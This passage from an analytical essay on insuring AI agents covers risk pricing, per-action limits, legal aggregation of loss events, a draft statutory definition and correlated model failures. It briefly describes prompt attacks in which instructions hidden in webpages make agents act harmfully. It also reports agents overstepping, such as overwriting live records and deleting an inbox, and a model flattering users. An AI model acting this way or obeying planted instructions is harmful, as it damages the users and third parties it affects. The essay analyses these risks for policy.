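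In one worked case, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then updates a company's live database. It takes ten actions, and eight, such as reading files and running tests, score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081. Updating the database scores 0.621 because the agent overwrites live records without a trial run. With $29,200 at stake and an estimated 22.1% chance of loss, the expected loss is $6,453. Dividing that equally would charge $645 for every action, even reading a file. A flat charge per action would also add a charge for a trial run, even though a trial run would make the update safer.

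### What the simulations found

Xu and colleagues tested their method on a synthetic portfolio generated in five runs of 5,000 episodes each. It had four kinds of customer, with average assets at risk ranging from $2,000 for customers that mostly looked up information to $250,000 for financial operations. A single price for everyone using the same AI product differed from an episode's expected loss by $17,700 on average, while a price based on the customer, task and trace differed by $569.

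Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000. When Xu and colleagues simulated customers' responses, low-risk customers left, which increased the share of financial customers and raised the price towards the cost of insuring them. As with premiums based on revenue, a legal duty to insure would not stop low-risk customers from switching insurers.

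The fall in error to $569 is probably a best case. The simulator gave each task a hidden probability of failure and generated the agent's actions from that probability, with some random noise. The traces therefore contained most of the information the insurer needed. The scoring method was much less informative on 5,000 real coding traces. Given one trace with a bad outcome and one without, it would rate the bad one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

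Xu and colleagues also applied their pricing method to 1,000 real records of coding agents, which they matched to the four customer types. For each type, they set the price using the other three and then tested it on that type.

| Customer type | Average assets at risk | Real records | Average error, single price | Average error, trace-based price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | $2,000 | 162 | $2,558 | $10 |
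| Customer support | $12,000 | 88 | $2,322 | $154 |
| Coding | $35,000 | 709 | $4,067 | $271 |
| Financial | $250,000 | 41 | $6,080 | $1,890 |

The agents' actions in these records were real, but Xu and colleagues assigned the dollar losses using scenarios, since nobody has a large set of paid claims for AI agents. They checked the scale of the losses against 31 public cases, ranging from an $812 award over an Air Canada chatbot's bad advice to the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, with a projected cost of $2.3 billion. A reviewer accepted 295 of 300 sample labels unchanged, but marked the reasoning behind the loss as fully convincing in only 53.7% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. This supports the method's general logic, but the amounts could still be far too high or too low. Xu and colleagues say the results show which pricing methods work better but are not insurance rates.

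### Why better prices did not prevent extreme losses

More accurate prices did not change the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes, partly because the simulated agents took the same actions whatever the insurer charged. A new price therefore changed who paid for a loss but not whether it happened.

Losses fell only when the insurer used the trace to stop or review dangerous actions. Xu and colleagues compared two ways to do this on the 1,000 real records. Intervening whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool affected 25.7% of episodes and reduced the average loss in the worst 5% to $5,018. Intervening only when the expected saving was greater than the cost affected 18.8% of episodes and reduced that average to $3,069, 72% lower than with no intervention. These figures depend on the study's assumptions about how much loss each review would prevent.

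A price can prevent a loss if the customer sees it before the agent acts. For the database update, the method adds a charge for extreme losses to the expected loss, which produces a premium of $12,324. The study puts the cost of a human review at $80 for a coding company. A customer who saw both numbers before the update would pay for the review, but a customer who received one bill at the end of the year would not have that choice.

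Accurate prices also did not keep the insurer solvent. In another simulation, each premium included an extra 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of periods. Adding the full amount raised this to 79.8%, but it cut the share of episodes where insurance was worth buying without extra precautions from 78.7% to 51.5%. An insurer with capital or reinsurance would survive more of the bad periods.

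### Agents without a fixed job

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer cannot price a general-purpose agent this way unless the agent has a defined role. An agent that only pays approved suppliers up to $10,000 produces thousands of similar traces, so an insurer can learn which patterns lead to losses. An agent told to "run the office" might book travel one day and rewrite the payroll software the next, so each trace resembles few others.

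Their mathematical argument concerns how many past episodes an insurer needs before the traces are sure to improve its prices. Ignoring some smaller terms, the number is proportional to:

B⁴ × R⁴ × d ÷ Δ²

B is the largest possible claim, R is the limit on the size of a trace's measurements, and d is the number of measurements. Δ is how much traces would reduce squared pricing error if the insurer had unlimited data. A role limits d by limiting what the insurer has to measure and how long a task can be. If an insurer records five measurements for each action, a ten-action task has 50 and a 1,000-action task has 5,000. The longer task then requires about 100 times as many past episodes, other things being equal.

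This shows how much data would be enough, but not that an insurer with less data must fail. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that software could compress a general-purpose agent's traces into a few measurements, but they argue that a claims handler could not explain the resulting price and a customer could not tell which activities the policy covered. That is a good argument against pricing such agents by trace, but insurers could still cover them using less precise pricing. They already use payroll or revenue to price policies for businesses whose employees do many kinds of work.

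A law that required trace-based pricing would therefore leave out many agents, including some of the riskiest. A law could instead let insurers use traces to price agents with fixed roles and charge a higher, cruder rate for the rest. Customers would then save money by giving an agent a narrower job.

### A retention on every action

The action works much worse as a unit for limits. Suppose an agent sends a supplier's $50,000 to the wrong account in 50 payments of $1,000. If the policy applies a $1,000 retention to each payment, it pays nothing. A customer might reasonably have expected the retention to be as trivial as the pure premium of 4 cents per action.

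The table shows how much an insurer would pay for the same $50,000 loss under different terms.

| Policy terms | One payment of $50,000 | Five payments of $10,000 | Fifty payments of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 retention per action | $49,000 | $45,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 limit per action, no retention | $10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $1,000 retention for the whole loss | $49,000 | $49,000 | $49,000 |

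Victims are worse off under a retention per action when a loss results from many small actions, and under a limit per action when it results from one large action. In every case the victim has lost $50,000 and had no control over how the agent divided that loss among actions.

If each of the 2,000 losses from the faulty update consisted of 50 such payments, there would be 100,000 actions. Retentions of $1,000 each would total $100 million, so the insurers would pay nothing. If the rule made insurers pay victims first and then collect the retentions, each customer would owe its insurer the full $100,000, and the policy would in effect be a bond.

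Small limits also cause a problem, because they add up across actions. If a law required $1 million of cover for every action, the 100 million actions in the running example would have nominal limits totaling $100 trillion a year. Insurers would insist on an annual aggregate limit, which would then determine how much victims could receive.

### What counts as one action

An agent can pay 40 suppliers by sending 40 instructions to a bank or by uploading one file. It can also delete a million records with a single command. A rule could count the instructions, the resulting payments and deletions, or the dollars transferred.

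Counting each instruction as one action rewards customers for bundling payments. At 4 cents per action, a customer that combines 100 payments into one file saves $3.96, and one that makes a million payments a year in such files saves $39,600. Bundling can also make mistakes larger, because a person who approves one file may not look at all 100 payments. Counting each payment removes the incentive to bundle.

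Customers may also split actions to avoid a threshold. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, sorts actions into seven classes:

- reading
- adding data
- changing data in a way that can be reversed
- destroying data
- moving a small amount of money
- moving a large amount of money
- making a commitment to an outside party, such as sending an email

The classification depends on what the tool does and the amount involved, so an agent cannot change it by describing the action differently. Small payments are approved in advance and carry no charge, which gives an agent or its operator a reason to split a large refund into five small ones. Chen proposes that the software recognise when the five belong together and treat them as one refund. To do this, the software needs a history of earlier actions and a way to tell five parts of one refund from five separate refunds.

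For payments, charging by the dollar would avoid most of these problems. The charge for fifty payments of $1,000 would be the same as for one payment of $50,000, so customers would gain nothing by bundling or splitting them. Deleted records and leaked files have no obvious equivalent to the dollar. An insurer could charge by the number of records affected, with a higher rate for sensitive ones, but it would have to decide how many deleted invoices should carry the same charge as one leaked medical file.

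### Deciding cover call by call

Some proposals call for insurance decisions while the agent is working. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes replacing annual liability cover with insurance for each action. Software prices an action before it happens and lets it proceed only if the charge fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise, the software substitutes something safer, such as a draft for a person to approve. The system charges for each action, but related actions draw on a shared budget, so even this system does not give each action an independent limit.

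*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes insuring a *job*, which the user and the agent's provider define in a signed agreement. In its example, a user asks an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The insurer charges a premium of 20 cents and requires the provider to put up $1 as collateral. If the job fails in a way the policy covers, the insurer pays the user's loss up to an agreed limit. The job is both the rating unit and the limit unit, however many calls to a bank's software it takes. This avoids 50 separate retentions unless someone splits one job into 50.

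The job is a natural unit for protecting the agent's user, who signs the agreement and can file a claim, but it is less suitable for protecting strangers. Cover is optional, and a user who declines it can let the job go ahead at their own risk. A compulsory scheme could not allow this when the agent might harm someone else. If the insurer refused to cover a job, the law would have to stop the agent from doing it or require another policy to cover the harm.

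Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, sells monitoring combined with insurance. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), it lists a company's agents and measures the risk of each one, then measures it again whenever the agent's model, tools or data change. It checks every decision against the company's rules and blocks those that break them. Harbor backs the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Neither report suggests that it sets a separate premium or limit for each decision, and a company can check each action while still insuring its agents under one policy.

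### Who keeps the logs

Charging per action requires records that many agents do not yet keep. Li, an actuary, describes how the OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because the agent left few records and might not behave the same way twice.

Storing logs is unlikely to be the main expense, because having people review them would cost much more. If each action in the running example produced 50 kilobytes of logs, a year's logs for all 1,000 customers would total about 5 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. If reviewers checked one action in 1,000, at $5 per action checked, the reviews would cost $500,000 a year, an eighth of the total pure premium.

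Full logs may also contain medical details, trade secrets or private messages. To calculate a usage-based premium, an insurer needs only the number of actions of each type, the amounts of money involved and the model version. The developer or customer could report this information and keep the full logs, which the insurer would see only after a claim or during an audit. Trace-based pricing, however, requires the insurer or its software to examine the order and content of individual actions.

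Customers may not want good logs, because a victim's lawyer can use them too. The formula from Xu and colleagues could make this worse. If poor logs reduced v from 0.9 to 0.45, the expected claim would fall by half, because the insurer would expect to reject or reduce more claims for lack of evidence. Keeping worse records could then lower the customer's premium while making it harder for its victims to get paid. A compulsory rule should require minimum logs and, when those logs are missing, make the customer prove that its agent did not cause the loss.

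Someone also has to check the number of actions reported. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can compare a customer's reported actions with its billing records. If the customer has downloaded the model, the only records may be the customer's own. The insurer could compare reported payments with bank statements, but it would have no similar way to check how many files the agent opened or deleted.

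## When many losses count as one event

Whatever the insured unit, the payout also depends on how many loss events the insurer counts. Suppose the developer in the running example has a liability policy with a $10 million per-event limit and no annual aggregate. The faulty update causes 2,000 losses of $50,000 each, two per customer. The table shows what the policy pays under three groupings and two retentions.

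| Grouping | $10,000 retention per event | $50,000 retention per event |
|---|---|---|
| All losses are one event | $10 million | $10 million |
| Each customer's two losses are one event | $90 million | $50 million |
| Each loss is one event | $80 million | Nothing |

When the retention is $10,000, victims fare worst if the update counts as one event, but when it is $50,000, they fare worst if each loss counts as a separate event. William explains in *Reinsurance and the Law of Aggregation* that grouping losses can help either the policyholder, who can add up small losses until they exceed the retention, or the insurer, who can apply a single limit to the total.

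If the law makes the insurer pay from the first dollar and collect the retention afterwards, counting more events can never reduce what victims receive. With 2,000 events and a $50,000 retention for each, the insurer would pay the full $100 million and then try to recover it from a developer with $20 million, so it would charge for the risk of not being repaid.

### Cause, effect, time and place

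When a policy does not settle the number of events, most American courts count causes. Losses from one uninterrupted cause are one occurrence, the usual American word for a loss event. A few courts count effects, so each injury is a separate occurrence. New York's courts look at how close the losses were in time and place, and whether one led directly to the next.

In 1959, New York's highest court counted two accidents where walls protecting neighbouring buildings had collapsed about 50 minutes apart in the same rainstorm. In 1973, it counted one where a car had hit an oncoming car and bounced into another. In 2007, it treated each person's exposure to asbestos in General Electric's turbines as a separate occurrence. General Electric had argued for a single occurrence because its excess policies paid only above a high threshold per occurrence.

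A court that counted causes would probably treat the faulty update as one occurrence, while a court that counted effects would find 2,000. New York's approach would probably also produce many occurrences, since the losses happen at unconnected businesses and none causes another. The insurer could therefore have to pay $10 million in one state and $80 million in another under the same policy.

### "Event"

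English courts often look at the "unities" of time, place, cause and human intention to decide whether losses arose from one event. Clifford Chance's *Coronavirus, Aggregation and Reinsurance* (2020) traces the test to an arbitration over airliners hijacked to Dawson's Field, an airstrip in Jordan, in 1970.

The leading court case followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Kuwait Airways had cover of $300 million for aircraft lost in any one occurrence at any one location. The judge found that the airline lost its planes when Iraqi forces captured the airport, so the losses were one occurrence. According to Mondaq's *Aggregation in reinsurance*, he said there would have been several occurrences if the planes had been lost only when the Iraqis flew them out on successive days. In a later case, the court treated the loss of a British Airways plane at the same airport as a separate event because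 it happened later.

Timing could matter just as much for a faulty update. The developer's insurer could argue that the harm became inevitable when the developer released the update, as the airline's losses did when the airport fell. The developer could reply that each loss occurred only when an agent sent a payment, and that the agents sent their payments on different days.

### The World Trade Center

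Two planes hit the World Trade Center's towers 17 minutes apart on 11 September 2001. The leaseholder, Silverstein Properties, argued that each crash was a separate occurrence and claimed the $3.55 billion insurance limit twice, according to Business Insurance's *Federal appeals court upholds WTC verdicts* (2006).

Most of the insurers had not yet issued final policies, so the answer depended on temporary contracts with different wording. A form drafted by the broker Willis treated all losses from one cause or a series of similar causes as one occurrence. In the first trial, which ended in April 2004, jurors decided that Swiss Re and several other insurers had agreed to this form and owed only one limit. Nine other insurers had used a form that did not define "occurrence", and in December a second jury found two occurrences under it. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that this could double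 Silverstein's recovery from those insurers to $2.2 billion.

A federal appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006, leaving Silverstein entitled to about $4.6 billion (Claims Journal, 2006). The court considered the "all-or-nothing supposition" mistaken, since the insurers had not all agreed to the same terms (PropertyCasualty360, *Appeals court upholds different WTC verdicts*, 2006).

English judges have also reached both answers. Clifford Chance describes a reinsurance case in which the judge used the four unities and found that the losses arose from one event, the attacks. In 2013 another judge had upheld an arbitration award that counted two events.

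### "Originating cause"

English courts read "originating cause" more broadly than "event". In *Axa v Field* (1996), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, said that an event happens at a particular time and place, whereas a cause can be a continuing state of affairs or the absence of something.

In *Caudle v Sharp* (1995), an underwriter at Lloyd's of London had signed 32 reinsurance contracts without properly investigating the asbestos claims they would bring. The Court of Appeal decided that his blind spot about asbestos was not an event, so each contract counted separately.

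Suppose a badly trained model often confuses suppliers with similar names, and its customers' agents pay the wrong ones throughout the year. A policy that groups losses by "originating cause" would probably group all of these together because they result from the same faulty training, while one that groups losses by "event" would probably treat each wrong payment, or each customer's wrong payments, separately.

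### "Related acts"

Professional liability policies often group claims that result from related acts or omissions. In 2003 the House of Lords considered such a clause after two companies in the Lloyds TSB group had paid more than £125 million to about 22,000 customers to whom they had mis-sold pensions. Their policy had a £1 million retention per claim, and each customer's claim was far below it. The companies argued that the claims should be grouped because they all came from one failure to train and supervise salespeople. The court held that each bad sale was a separate act and that the poor training did not link them, so the insurers paid nothing.

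The UK Supreme Court's *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017) concerned compulsory insurance, which makes it especially relevant to an AI insurance mandate. English solicitors must carry professional liability cover on minimum terms, which let insurers treat several claims as one if they arise from "similar acts or omissions in a series of related matters or transactions".

A firm of solicitors held investors' money for two holiday developments, one in Turkey and one in Morocco. The investors said the firm had released the money to the developers without adequate security. They claimed more than £10 million in total, and the policy paid up to £3 million per claim. The insurer wanted a single £3 million limit to apply to all the claims together.

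Everyone agreed that the firm's acts were similar, so the courts had to decide what made transactions "related":

- The trial judge said that the transactions had to depend on one another. They did not, so the investors' claims stayed separate.
- The Court of Appeal said that the transactions needed an "intrinsic" relationship, and not just a shared link to something else.
- The Supreme Court said that they needed some real interconnection, which a court should judge objectively from all the facts.

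The Supreme Court grouped the claims within each development because the investors had put money into the same project and shared the same trust. It kept the claims from the two developments separate because the sites, investors and trusts were different. The insurer therefore faced at most two limits, or £6 million. Some investors had moved their money from the Turkish development to the Moroccan one, and the court said that each of these investors' two claims should count together.

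After the faulty update, an insurer could easily show that the agents' mistakes were similar. But the customers' payments involve different businesses, accounts and purposes, and often have only the model in common. A court that followed *Woodman* would probably treat each customer's losses separately from the other customers' losses, and might group the two losses at each customer. With that grouping, the policy pays $90 million with the smaller retention (the middle row of the first table).

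### Batch clauses

Manufacturers have a similar problem when one defect affects many cheap products. Suppose a bad part in one production run of phone chargers causes 300 fires, each costing $20,000. The maker's policy has a $25,000 retention and a $5 million limit per event. If each fire is a separate event, the policy pays nothing. If all the fires are one event, they total $6 million and the policy pays its full $5 million.

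A *batch clause* in a product liability policy counts many losses as one event. It typically groups all injuries and damage from the same defect in the same batch, and treats them as happening on the date of the first loss. Some clauses define a batch as one production run, while others include every product with the same defect, which for a design fault can mean every unit the company has sold. The German model policy for medicines uses the broader definition.

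The nearest equivalent to a production run is probably a release of a model. Developers record when they release each version, so it would be easier to check which release was involved than whether the customers' transactions were related. But a fault in one version of a model can carry over into many later versions, whereas production runs are usually physically separate.

The dating rule can also reduce cover. Suppose the developer releases the faulty update on 30 December and withdraws it on 2 January, half the losses fall in each year, and each year's policy has a $10 million per-event limit. A batch clause puts all the losses in the first year, so the two policies together pay $10 million. Without the clause, each policy might pay $10 million.

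### Four kinds of AI loss

The table shows how English courts might group losses from AI agents under the three wordings. These predictions are uncertain because they are based on cases about aircraft, pensions and property investments.

| What the losses have in common | "Event" | "Originating cause" | Similar acts in related transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same update | One if the release is the event, many if each mistake is | One | Probably one per customer |
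| The same bad training data | Many | Probably one | Probably one per customer |
| The same prompt attack | One if the losses happen close together | Probably one | Probably one per customer |
| Similar errors with no known cause | Many | Many, unless somebody finds a cause | At most one per customer |

Bad training data can cause losses over several years and across several versions of a model. The developer may also be unable to show that the data caused a particular mistake. It could train another model without that data and compare the two, but this would be expensive for a large model.

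In a prompt attack, an attacker hides instructions in a webpage or document to make an agent that reads it do something harmful. If the agents of 300 customers read the same page in an afternoon, the losses share a cause and a human intention, and they happen close together. If a stranger copies the instructions to another website a month later, the wording is the same but the attacker is different. The policy should state which of these factors determine whether losses count as one event.

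Similar errors with no known cause should usually count as separate events. Otherwise, a broad clause could combine ordinary claims into one loss that exceeds the retention. The running example has 100 unrelated claims of $20,000 a year. If each is a separate event with a $50,000 retention, the policy pays nothing. If the policy used the Willis form's wording, the developer could argue that the claims came from "a series of similar causes" and were therefore one event, and the policy would pay $1.95 million. The insurer might have priced the policy on the assumption that it would never pay these claims.

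Trout and colleagues say that tests based on time and physical closeness work poorly for digital risks. They suggest that insurers state in the policy which facts, or "unifying factors," make several losses count as one. For example, an insurer could specify whether similar false outputs from one bad dataset count as a single loss. They leave the choice of factors open and ask industry bodies to publish model policy wording.

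Naming the factors would prevent much of the argument about what a policy means, but people would still argue about what happened. Trout and colleagues point out that when a policy excludes a model provider's failures, it is often impossible to tell without good logs whether a loss came from the model or from how the customer had set it up. Grouping losses by technical cause requires the same evidence.

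### One intrusion or 17,600 actions

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much the number of events can depend on what is counted. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a single intrusion with more than 17,000 recorded events. Fortune (2026) later reported the company's figure of 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of them unsuccessful. OpenAI (2026) also described the attack as one security incident.

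An insurer could therefore treat the intrusion as one event, or count events by its five days, about 700 attacking agents or 17,600 actions. Suppose the attack had caused $5 million of insured losses, spread evenly across the events, and the policy had a $10,000 retention per event. The insurer would pay $4.99 million for one event and $4.95 million for five. It would pay nothing if it counted each agent or action as an event, because the average loss, about $7,100 per agent or $284 per action, would be below the retention.

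Engineers also use "event" to mean a single log entry. If an insurance policy for AI agents doesn't define the word, a lawyer could argue that thousands of events occurred.

### The European Parliament's "same operation"

The European Parliament tried to define a similar unit in 2020. It voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the European Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI (European Parliament, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, 2020). The attached draft would have made operators of listed high-risk systems liable for harm without proof of fault.

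The draft would also have required the *frontend operator*, usually the business using the system, to insure its operation, and the *backend operator*, which supplied continuing data and technical support, to insure its services. It asked for an investigation of whether insurance could attach to the product instead of the responsible person.

Compensation had two maximum amounts:

- €2 million for death or injury
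- €1 million for property damage and for other significant harm that led to a verifiable economic loss

If several people suffered harm from "the same operation of the same high-risk AI-system", they would have to share the maximum, and each person's payment would fall by the same proportion.

The draft did not define "operation." Suppose its rules applied to the faulty update in the running example, with one euro equal to one dollar. If the developer running the updated model counts as one operation, the 2,000 victims share €1 million, or €500 each. If each agent instance's work counts as a separate operation, every victim receives the full €50,000.

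The draft justified the low maximum by saying that it covered one person's harm from a single operation, whereas the European cap for identical products covered many products with the same defect. This explanation adds to the confusion, because the article on compensation applied the same maximum to several people together. For disasters with losses far above the maximum, the draft encouraged countries to set up temporary compensation funds.

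None of this became law. In 2022 the Commission instead proposed a directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused their harm, as the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains. The proposal had no cap and no duty to insure. The Commission withdrew that proposal too, in a notice published on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

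### Model wording for one AI loss event

A statute could define a loss event and require every compulsory policy to use the definition. The following wording is a starting point:

1. Losses are one loss event if they are the direct consequence of one of these causes:
   - one fault in one change to a model or its software, even if the developer released the change in stages
   - one defective set of training data
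   - one attack, meaning the same harmful instructions spread by one person or by people acting together
2. Losses are not one loss event merely because they are similar, involve the same model or result from the same careless practice.
3. If losses fit more than one of these causes, the change to the model determines the grouping.
4. Whoever wants to group losses must prove the common cause. Otherwise, losses that one customer's agents cause through the same kind of error within seven days are one loss event.
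5. A loss event belongs to the policy year in which its first loss happens.
6. The insurer pays victims from the first dollar, up to the limit. It may then collect one retention per loss event from the policyholder.

The phrase "direct consequence" comes from the Principles of Reinsurance Contract Law, a set of model rules that William compares with English law. The seven-day period adapts the "hours clauses" in reinsurance contracts, which might count all of a storm's damage within 72 hours as one event. The period also prevents an insurer from applying a separate retention to each payment when an agent sends $50,000 to the wrong account in 50 payments.

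This wording makes the faulty update one event. The developer's $10 million policy would then pay each victim $5,000 of the $50,000 they had lost. Clearer wording does not increase the limit, so a legislature that defines an event broadly also needs to require a high per-event limit. The definition matters much less for a policy held by a customer. A customer's policy with a $1 million limit and first-dollar payment pays the customer's two victims a total of $100,000, whether their losses count as one event or two.

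"One fault" is probably the weakest part of the definition. Suppose an update makes some agents pay the wrong suppliers and others delete records, and each problem causes $50 million of losses. The policy pays $20 million if these are two faults but $10 million if they are one. A court could ask whether a single correction would have stopped both problems, but withdrawing the whole update would stop both even if they were unrelated.

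The developer would also hold most of the evidence. It could rerun the customers' tasks on the old and new versions to see whether the update made the mistakes more common, but it would have a reason to favor the answer that gave it more insurance cover. The statute should therefore give insurers and victims access to the test results, release records and relevant logs.

Assigning every loss to the year of the first one could leave too little money for the victims of a fault that lasts for years. Early claims over a bad dataset might use up the limit before later victims had lost anything. A legislature could provide that a new loss event begins once the developer has learned of the fault and had a reasonable time to correct it. Later victims would get a new limit, and the developer would owe another retention. Insurers would probably object to funding a new limit for a developer that had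 failed to act.

However carefully customers' policies are worded, the insurer's own reinsurance may define an event differently, which William calls an "aggregation gap". Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 customers, owes $100 million after the faulty update, and has reinsurance for losses above $20 million per event. If the reinsurance contract treats the update as one event, the insurer recovers $80 million. If it treats each customer's $100,000 loss as a separate event, the insurer recovers nothing and might become insolvent before it has paid every victim. A regulator could prevent this by requiring insurers that sell compulsory AI cover to buy reinsurance that defines an event the same way as their policies.

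## Paying when one fault harms many customers at once

A clear definition of a loss event settles how many coverage limits apply, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has the money to pay. Insurers normally manage uncertain losses by covering more people. When the same fault can harm all of those people, covering more of them only increases what the insurer may owe.

### Why more customers do not help

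Ordinary claims become more predictable as an insurer gains customers. The usual measure is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical year's losses are from the average. For the 100 unrelated claims of $20,000 in the example, it is about $200,000, or $200 per customer. With 10,000 similar customers it would be $63 per customer, and with 100,000 it would be $20.

Xu and colleagues give a formula for losses that share a cause. Suppose a bad year, such as one with a faulty update, has probability q. As the number of insured units grows, the variance of the average loss per unit (the square of the standard deviation) approaches:

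q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a bad year − average loss in a normal year)²

The number of units does not appear in the formula, so adding units cannot remove this variance. In the example, q is 0.02, and losses per customer average $102,000 in a bad year and $2,000 in a normal one. The variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × $100,000², so the standard deviation is $14,000 per customer, or $14 million for 1,000 customers. This is seventy times the figure for ordinary claims.

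Changing the insured unit does not change the standard deviation of total losses. The average loss per agent instance is either $5,100 or $100, with a standard deviation of $700. Multiplying that by 20,000 instances gives the same $14 million.

Using different models helps if they fail independently. Suppose half the instances run on a second developer's model, and each model has a 2% annual chance of a fault that causes $50 million of losses. The standard deviation of annual losses falls to about $10 million. Years with a fault become almost twice as common, at about 4%, but both models fail in the same year only about once in 2,500 years.

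The benefit shrinks if the models tend to fail together. If a fault in one model meant about an even chance of a fault in the other, the standard deviation would be about $12 million. Splitting the work among any number of such models could not bring it below about $10 million.

### What the capital costs

To survive the faulty update, an insurer of all 1,000 customers needs $98 million on top of its $4 million in pure premiums. Investors who provide that capital want a return for putting it at risk. At 8% a year, it costs $7.8 million. Adding the $2 million expected loss, cover for the faulty update costs about $9.8 million a year, or $9,800 per customer. (The true figure would be slightly lower, because the extra premium could itself pay claims.)

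Ordinary claims require far less capital. An insurer would need about $500,000 to cover them in all but one year in 200, and holding that capital would cost $40,000 a year.

With two independent models, the same one-in-200 standard would require $48 million, enough to pay for a fault in either model but not in both. Cover for faulty updates would then cost about $5.8 million a year. So an insurer has good reason to ask which model each customer uses, and to charge less if few of its other customers use the same one.

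### How many models customers use

Trout and colleagues' figure of more than 80% for three providers is broadly in line with two surveys by venture capital firms. a16z found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models, and that 44% of companies used Anthropic's models in production. The 100 executives it polled expected OpenAI to have 53% of spending in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each, according to The Decoder, which notes that a16z invests in OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, instead put Anthropic first in its *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, with 32% of business use in mid-2025, ahead of OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%.

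The providers' ranking matters less to an insurer than how concentrated the market is. If faults are independent and equally likely, the standard deviation is $14 million multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared market shares. Counting all the smaller providers as one, the shares that a16z's executives expected give $8.4 million, and Menlo's give $7.1 million. Both are well below the $14 million for a single model, but only if the faults are independent.

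### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two mistaken models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but accurate models shared more errors even when different companies built them.

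Forecasting tests also suggest that AI models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

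Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value, and compared the rest. The more capable two models were, the more similar their remaining behavior was. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, although with only 21 pairs of models the test could have missed a small effect.

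In simulated markets, agents with accurate information kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did, so acting alike was useful. But when every agent read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors in markets made up entirely of AI agents rose to between five and seven times the baseline. An attacker might exploit the same weakness by planting false payment instructions where many customers' agents would read them.

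A customer can choose models that differ more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models structured their answers to unrelated prompts. When groups of five models chosen for these differences voted by majority, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The improvement is useful but modest, and it requires running five models.

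In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) dispute how much of this agreement is surprising, since models may fail together because some questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty in the data Kim and colleagues used, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than expected. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would be counted as a hard question. They say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

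If every model misreads the same kind of invoice, it may not matter much to an insurer whether the invoices are hard or the models are alike, because the claims arrive either way. The timing of the claims matters more, and none of these studies measures it. Two models that misread the same invoices will cause a steady flow of claims, which an insurer can price. The losses become dangerous when something triggers the shared weakness everywhere at once, such as a new attack or a change in a widely used invoice format. But a bad update by one developer need not affect another developer's model, even if the two models usually make similar mistakes.

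The evidence therefore supports giving some credit for using several providers, but less than full independence would justify.

### What real faults have cost

In a mild example of a faulty update, OpenAI changed GPT-4o in 2025 to be more agreeable, and the model began flattering users and reinforcing delusions. OpenAI withdrew the change about a week later, according to Trout and colleagues. They also describe a vulnerability that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Researchers found the vulnerability before it caused any known large loss.

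The 2024 CrowdStrike outage is a better guide to the size of the losses. On 19 July, the security company released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding planes and closing businesses. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The average was $44 million per company, but airlines lost $143 million each and manufacturers $6 million. Health care had the largest total, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

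Parametrix expected cyber insurance to pay no more than 10% to 20% of the losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many companies had large retentions and low limits. Fortune (2024) reported similar estimates from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ($300 million to $1 billion) and the risk modelling firm CyberCube ($400 million to $1.5 billion). Guy Carpenter thought the outage had affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance.

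Insurers coped easily in 2024, mostly because their policies left customers to bear the loss. If an AI insurance rule produced the same result, each of the 2,000 victims in the running example would receive between $5,000 and $10,000 of the $50,000 they lost. A rule that made insurers pay from the first dollar, with adequate coverage limits, would compensate the victims properly but would remove much of what protected insurers in 2024.

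### Quick fixes and backup models

Trout and colleagues consider the risk of many simultaneous AI losses low or manageable for now. Developers patch faults quickly and rebuild much of their software every few months, so old weaknesses have less time to build up. Each large provider also runs several kinds of model, which can fail in different ways. Most companies that build AI applications keep a second provider ready in case the first fails. Attacks that could spread across most agents have so far appeared only as demonstrations.

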